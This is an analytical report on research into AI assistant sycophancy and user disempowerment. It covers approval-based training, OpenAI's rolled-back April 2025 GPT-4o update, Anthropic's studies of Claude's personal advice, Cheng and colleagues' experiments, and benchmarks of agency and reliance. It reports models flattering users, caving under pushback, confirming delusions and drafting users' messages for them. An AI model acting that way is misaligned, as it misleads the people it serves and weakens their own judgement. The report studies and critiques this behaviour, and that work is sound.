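Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe a common method for this second stage. People judge the model's replies, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their judgements. The assistant then writes more replies, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers now also use training examples based on documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but human feedback is still central.

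An assistant trained in this way learns to give replies that people welcome. Such training comes close to treating acceptance as proof of care, as Kittay's idea of completion does, and has the same weakness. The retired accountant would have given a thumbs-up to the friend who called his memoir wonderful. Kittay at least allows people to judge the care years later, whereas chatbot users rate replies immediately. The woman might approve of a draft on Sunday and wish by Christmas that she had never sent it.

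In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

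OpenAI had also relied on approval when it decided to release the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users. Their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the update had made the model better at pleasing users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised not to release models that behave badly, even if the users who try them are pleased.

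Ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, and picked out those in which Claude risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their values gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

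The same researchers tested whether a preference model would make the problem worse. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to lead it to take over a user's judgement. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then chose among them. Its choices contained about the same share of bad replies as the whole set. This is less alarming than the thumbs-up data, but the preference model wasn't correcting the problem either.

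### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the newest figures on sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered out repeat users, and found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A Claude model graded the replies for willingness to disagree, to hold a position under pressure, to praise ideas only as much as they deserved, and to speak frankly.

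The grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Claude sometimes agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18 per cent of those conversations compared with 9 per cent of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic therefore created artificial conversations in which users criticise Claude's first answer or give large amounts of one-sided detail, and used them in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested both models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though they had written the earlier replies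 themselves.

In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

This looks like real progress, but Anthropic was testing its own product with its own model as the grader, and it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. The halving applies to conversations that had already gone wrong, so the rate in ordinary conversations about relationships may not have fallen from 25 to about 12 per cent. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview date from spring 2026 and seem to be the newest models with published results of this kind. It is unclear how assistants released since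 then would score.

Anthropic's grader scores frank correction as the right answer. That fits deferential care when the user has asked for an opinion, and mildly intervening care when they haven't. But rewarding firmness could also teach an assistant to hold its position when new details should change its answer. A user who adds a lot of detail may be making excuses, or she may be explaining, after an unsympathetic first answer, that her mother used to lock her out at night.

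In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared people with 11 earlier models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47 per cent more often than human advisers did.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers had been blamed by the readers. In 51 per cent of cases, the models' replies described the writer as not at fault. On a third set of prompts, describing potentially harmful acts such as deceiving someone, the replies endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side.

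Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which Reddit readers had blamed the main character, read an AI reply that either took that character's side or didn't, and answered questions as though they were the character. In the other, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

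People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflicts rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people who had talked to the other chatbot. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the experiment with the written conflicts, at 62 and 28 per cent.

Participants in both experiments nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on approval would therefore favour the replies that made people less willing to mend a quarrel. One possible reason for the harm is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view.

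Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to make amends as the good outcome, so their standard is care that preserves relationships. This is reasonable when someone has behaved badly. But when participants discussed their own lives, the researchers heard only one side of the story. Although they had asked for conflicts like those in which Reddit readers blamed the person who wrote the post, some participants may still have been in the right. A man who has spent years apologising to a brother who bullies him might be better off less willing to apologise.

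The researchers also measured what people intended to do after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, not what they later did. Their human advisers were popular Reddit commenters and professional columnists, and the researchers point out that these advisers' views probably reflect American norms.

### Leaving decisions to the user

An assistant can take over a user's judgement without flattering her. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Nobody can reliably read a user's values from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated this potential in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, on a four-step scale from none to severe.

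Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations about software. In some relationship conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others, the user kept coming back for Claude to write the next message to a love interest, which it did, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately because the words didn't feel like theirs.

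Sharma and colleagues' ideal is a demanding form of deferential care. They think people have to discover their own values, and that even a well-intentioned assistant can disempower them by substituting its values for theirs. On this view, doing whatever the user asks isn't enough. If a man asks Claude to write fifty messages to a woman he likes and it does, she gets to know Claude's way of writing instead of his. A more respectful assistant might ask him, after the third message, what he wants to tell her.

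The 8 per cent figure is approximate. In a check against human ratings, Claude's rating was within one step over 95 per cent of the time, but one step separates a mild case, which the figure excludes, from a moderate one, which it includes. The researchers also studied each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. In the conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

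In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of on real conversations. They kept 500 questions for each of six behaviours that they thought would support people's agency. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for particular faults. The table gives the average scores. Its last column classifies the behaviours by kind of care, which is this report's interpretation and not part of the paper.

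| What the assistant should do | Average score | Kind of care this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% | Deferential |
| Accept an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% | Deferential |
| Correct a false statement without being asked | 39.6% | Mildly intervening |
| Leave a major decision to a user who asks it to decide | 39.2% | Deferential about the decision, but not about the request |
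| Guide a learner who has asked not to hear the answer | 33.5% | Deferential |
| Decline to become a user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% | Intervening, to protect human relationships |

Leaving decisions to the user is the strangest of the behaviors tested. In the test, a user asks the assistant to make a major decision for her, such as whether to quit a job. She explains why it should decide, citing stress for example, and says she will act on its answer. To score well, the assistant has to protect her authority by refusing her request. A liberal could object that adults are entitled to follow someone else's advice, as they often do with doctors. Most assistants hesitated but still recommended something, roughly as a frank friend would.

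Anthropic's models scored highest at leaving decisions to users (59.5 per cent), and xAI's scored lowest (17.8 per cent). But Anthropic's models scored lowest at accepting unusual values, with 25.1 per cent compared with 56.2 for Meta's. Those questions involved users who cared more about something like palindromes than about money. If a man preferred a lower-paid job because the company's name was a palindrome, an assistant that kept mentioning the salary would lose marks, even if it ended by telling him that the choice was his. Anthropic's models apparently tended to let users decide while trying to change what the users based their decisions on.

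Anthropic's models also scored lower over time on declining close relationships with users, falling from 93.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 12.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. This was a change for the worse if an assistant should turn down a lonely man who asks it to be his girlfriend. Sturgeon and colleagues think it generally should, but they accept that some people disagree and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

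They also asked 468 people to mark 900 of the replies. The marks o3 gave were closer to the average human mark than one person's marks usually were to everyone else's. This suggests that o3 is a reasonable marker, but also that people disagree about what respecting someone's agency requires. All the questions were in English. Each allowed only one reply, so the test would miss an assistant that takes over gradually, as Claude did with the love messages.

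### Loneliness and reliance on AI

Researchers who study reliance on AI mostly take relationship-preserving care as the ideal, counting time with other people as a gain and strong attachment to a chatbot as a warning sign. In the newest experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 gave it up for one day. The 14-day group felt less lonely, had more social interactions and spent more time socialising than the one-day group. Their working time didn't change.

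This is good evidence that something about using AI was displacing human company, but it doesn't show what. The participants gave up AI altogether, whether they had used it for companionship or for work, and they knew how long they were supposed to go without it. A man who can't ask a chatbot how to cook lentils may ring his sister instead, and the call may do him good even if no chatbot discouraged him from ringing her. If that is what happened, an assistant could support users' connections with other people in every reply, as OpenAI's rule asks, and still leave its users lonelier.

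In an earlier trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on how they dealt with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

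The two trials are compatible, because adding one daily chat is different from taking away every AI tool a person uses, and a trial with 183 people could easily miss a small effect. Together they suggest that companion chatbots are less harmful to the average user than some critics fear, and that general use of AI may be worse for people's social lives than it seems.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI. In it, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether people typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an engaging one, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Neither the format nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people,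 emotional dependence or problematic use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This may mean that heavy use harms people, or that lonely people use chatbots more. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't control how much people used the chatbot and had no comparison group that went without one.

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from a test of whether ChatGPT followed the company's rules when replying to people who seemed too attached to it. The rules include encouraging people to spend time with others. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated version of GPT-5 followed the rules 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that it gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies.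 OpenAI estimated that replies breaking these rules had become about 80 per cent less common in ordinary use.

These figures describe what ChatGPT wrote, not how it affected the people who read it. OpenAI's sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI ends by asking what makes ChatGPT feel easier than people. Answering will keep the user talking to ChatGPT for longer, but the question may still be worth asking because the answer could reveal, for example, that he is afraid of boring his friends. Only a study that followed him for some weeks could show whether he then contacted any of them.

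Counting calls and meetings also doesn't measure reciprocity, which care ethicists consider important. Liu and Ishfaq say that turning to chatbots for emotional support risks discouraging it. Someone who takes all her troubles to an assistant may see her friends as often as before, but they no longer get the chance to look after her, and she may be slower to notice when they need care.

### Advice in other languages and cultures

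Nobody seems to have published a test of whether assistants give different advice about family conflict in different languages, or to people from different cultures, so we don't know whether a woman who writes in Zulu about leaving her mother would get the same reply as one who writes in English. This missing research matters more because Cheng and colleagues compared assistants with American advisers. An assistant could come closer to those advisers and still give advice that most people in Seoul or Harare would find cold.

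The closest evidence comes from a study of career advice, *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*. Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025) asked six models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5, about starting a computing career in ten African countries. They checked the 60 answers for references to local industries, languages, policies and institutions. On average, the models scored 35.4 per cent of the possible marks for awareness of local conditions. The paper also cites AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages, on which models do much worse than they do in English.

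These models are old now, and knowing about employers in Zambia is different from knowing what a Zambian daughter owes her mother. Every conception of care requires a helper to know the person's circumstances, so the study doesn't favour one over another. A test of family advice could not be so neutral. A marker who deducted points whenever an assistant didn't suggest that a user in Harare consult the elders would be assuming that the user wanted relationship-preserving care because of where she lived.

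*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes Karabo, a counselling chatbot that South African researchers tried to build around the ideals of Ubuntu. They started with 5,711 exchanges from an existing collection of conversations between counsellors and clients. The counsellors used cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question negative thoughts and return to worthwhile activities.

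An older OpenAI model then rewrote the counsellors' replies in five steps. It added ideas from Ubuntu, simplified the English, replaced clinical words such as "depression" with descriptions of how the person felt, and inserted Bible verses and African proverbs where it classified them as suitable. To add a proverb, the program picked one at random from a list of 100 and had the model check whether it fitted. After three failed attempts, the program left the reply unchanged. Forane and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the rewritten replies.

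Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten exchanges at an average of 3.35 out of 5. The Ubuntu step and the proverbs scored 3.82 and 3.86, but the Bible verses scored only 2.36, and one comment was that religious remarks don't generally belong in psychological practice. Forane and colleagues attribute the low score to the secular habits of Western psychology. This explanation is not very convincing, because they also say two of the psychologists have a grounding in African psychology. The psychologists may have thought it unwise to quote scripture to clients whose beliefs they didn't know.

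The ratings show that three experts found much of the training material acceptable, but not that Karabo helps anyone or even practises Ubuntu. The researchers tried the finished model on nine cases that they had written with the psychologists' help, and no clients took part. They acknowledge that the model used to add the Ubuntu ideas had learnt about Ubuntu mainly from Western sources. Their description of that step is also puzzling, because it names the principles to add as control, commitment and challenge, which are closer to advice on coping with stress than to Metz's idea of sharing a life.

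In the first case, the user is an eldest child who has just finished school and become the family's main earner. They can't sleep and would like to "live a bit", but fear their family would be ashamed to hear it. Karabo says it is fine to want to enjoy life, suggests talking to someone they trust, and offers an opening sentence for the conversation. This is sensible, relationship-preserving care, but an assistant with no special training might well have suggested the same. An Ubuntu thinker would probably also ask what the rest of the family could do for the eldest child, since solidarity is supposed to be mutual.

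### How one reply can pass and fail

Suppose the woman takes her request to an assistant. She says that she has thought about it for a year and that peace and quiet matter more to her than family. She calls her mother a narcissist and asks for a short message saying that she won't be in touch again. The table shows how three possible replies would probably score under Anthropic's grading for sycophancy, Sturgeon and colleagues' test of whether an assistant accepts a user's values, and OpenAI's standard for emotional reliance. None of these was designed for exactly this request, so the scores are guesses.

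| The assistant's reply | Sycophancy | User's values | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that her mother is a narcissist and writes the message | Fails, because it has heard only one side | Passes, because it acts on what she says matters to her | Fails, because it suggests nobody she could talk to |
| Says it has heard only one side, and asks her to talk to her aunt before it writes anything | Passes | Fails, because it steers her back towards her family | Passes |
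| Writes the message, says it can't judge her mother from one account, and asks who could keep her company that evening | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last reply looks best, and many people would be glad to get it from a friend, but other researchers could still mark it down. Sharma and colleagues might count the ready-made message as a step towards letting Claude act for her, though probably a mild one, since she made the decision herself and asked for a single message. Cheng and colleagues would count the reply as harmful if she was less willing to make peace afterwards, even though the assistant had politely declined to judge her mother.

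Passing every test also becomes harder if the conversation continues. Suppose the woman objects that the assistant doesn't know her mother, who used to lock her out at night, and asks it to say that she is right to leave. An assistant scores better with Anthropic's grader if it keeps its position when a user pushes back, but better on the test of values if it accepts what she cares about and stops steering her. If it mentions the aunt again, it may do well on reliance, but it starts to behave like Kenofer's friend who raises the same doubt every week.

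If her story is true, the assistant should probably tell her that it was wrong to lock her out at night and that she has good reason to leave. If she is exaggerating after a bad week, the same reply would be the flattery that Cheng and colleagues warn about. Neither the assistant nor someone grading the reply from a transcript can tell which is the case.
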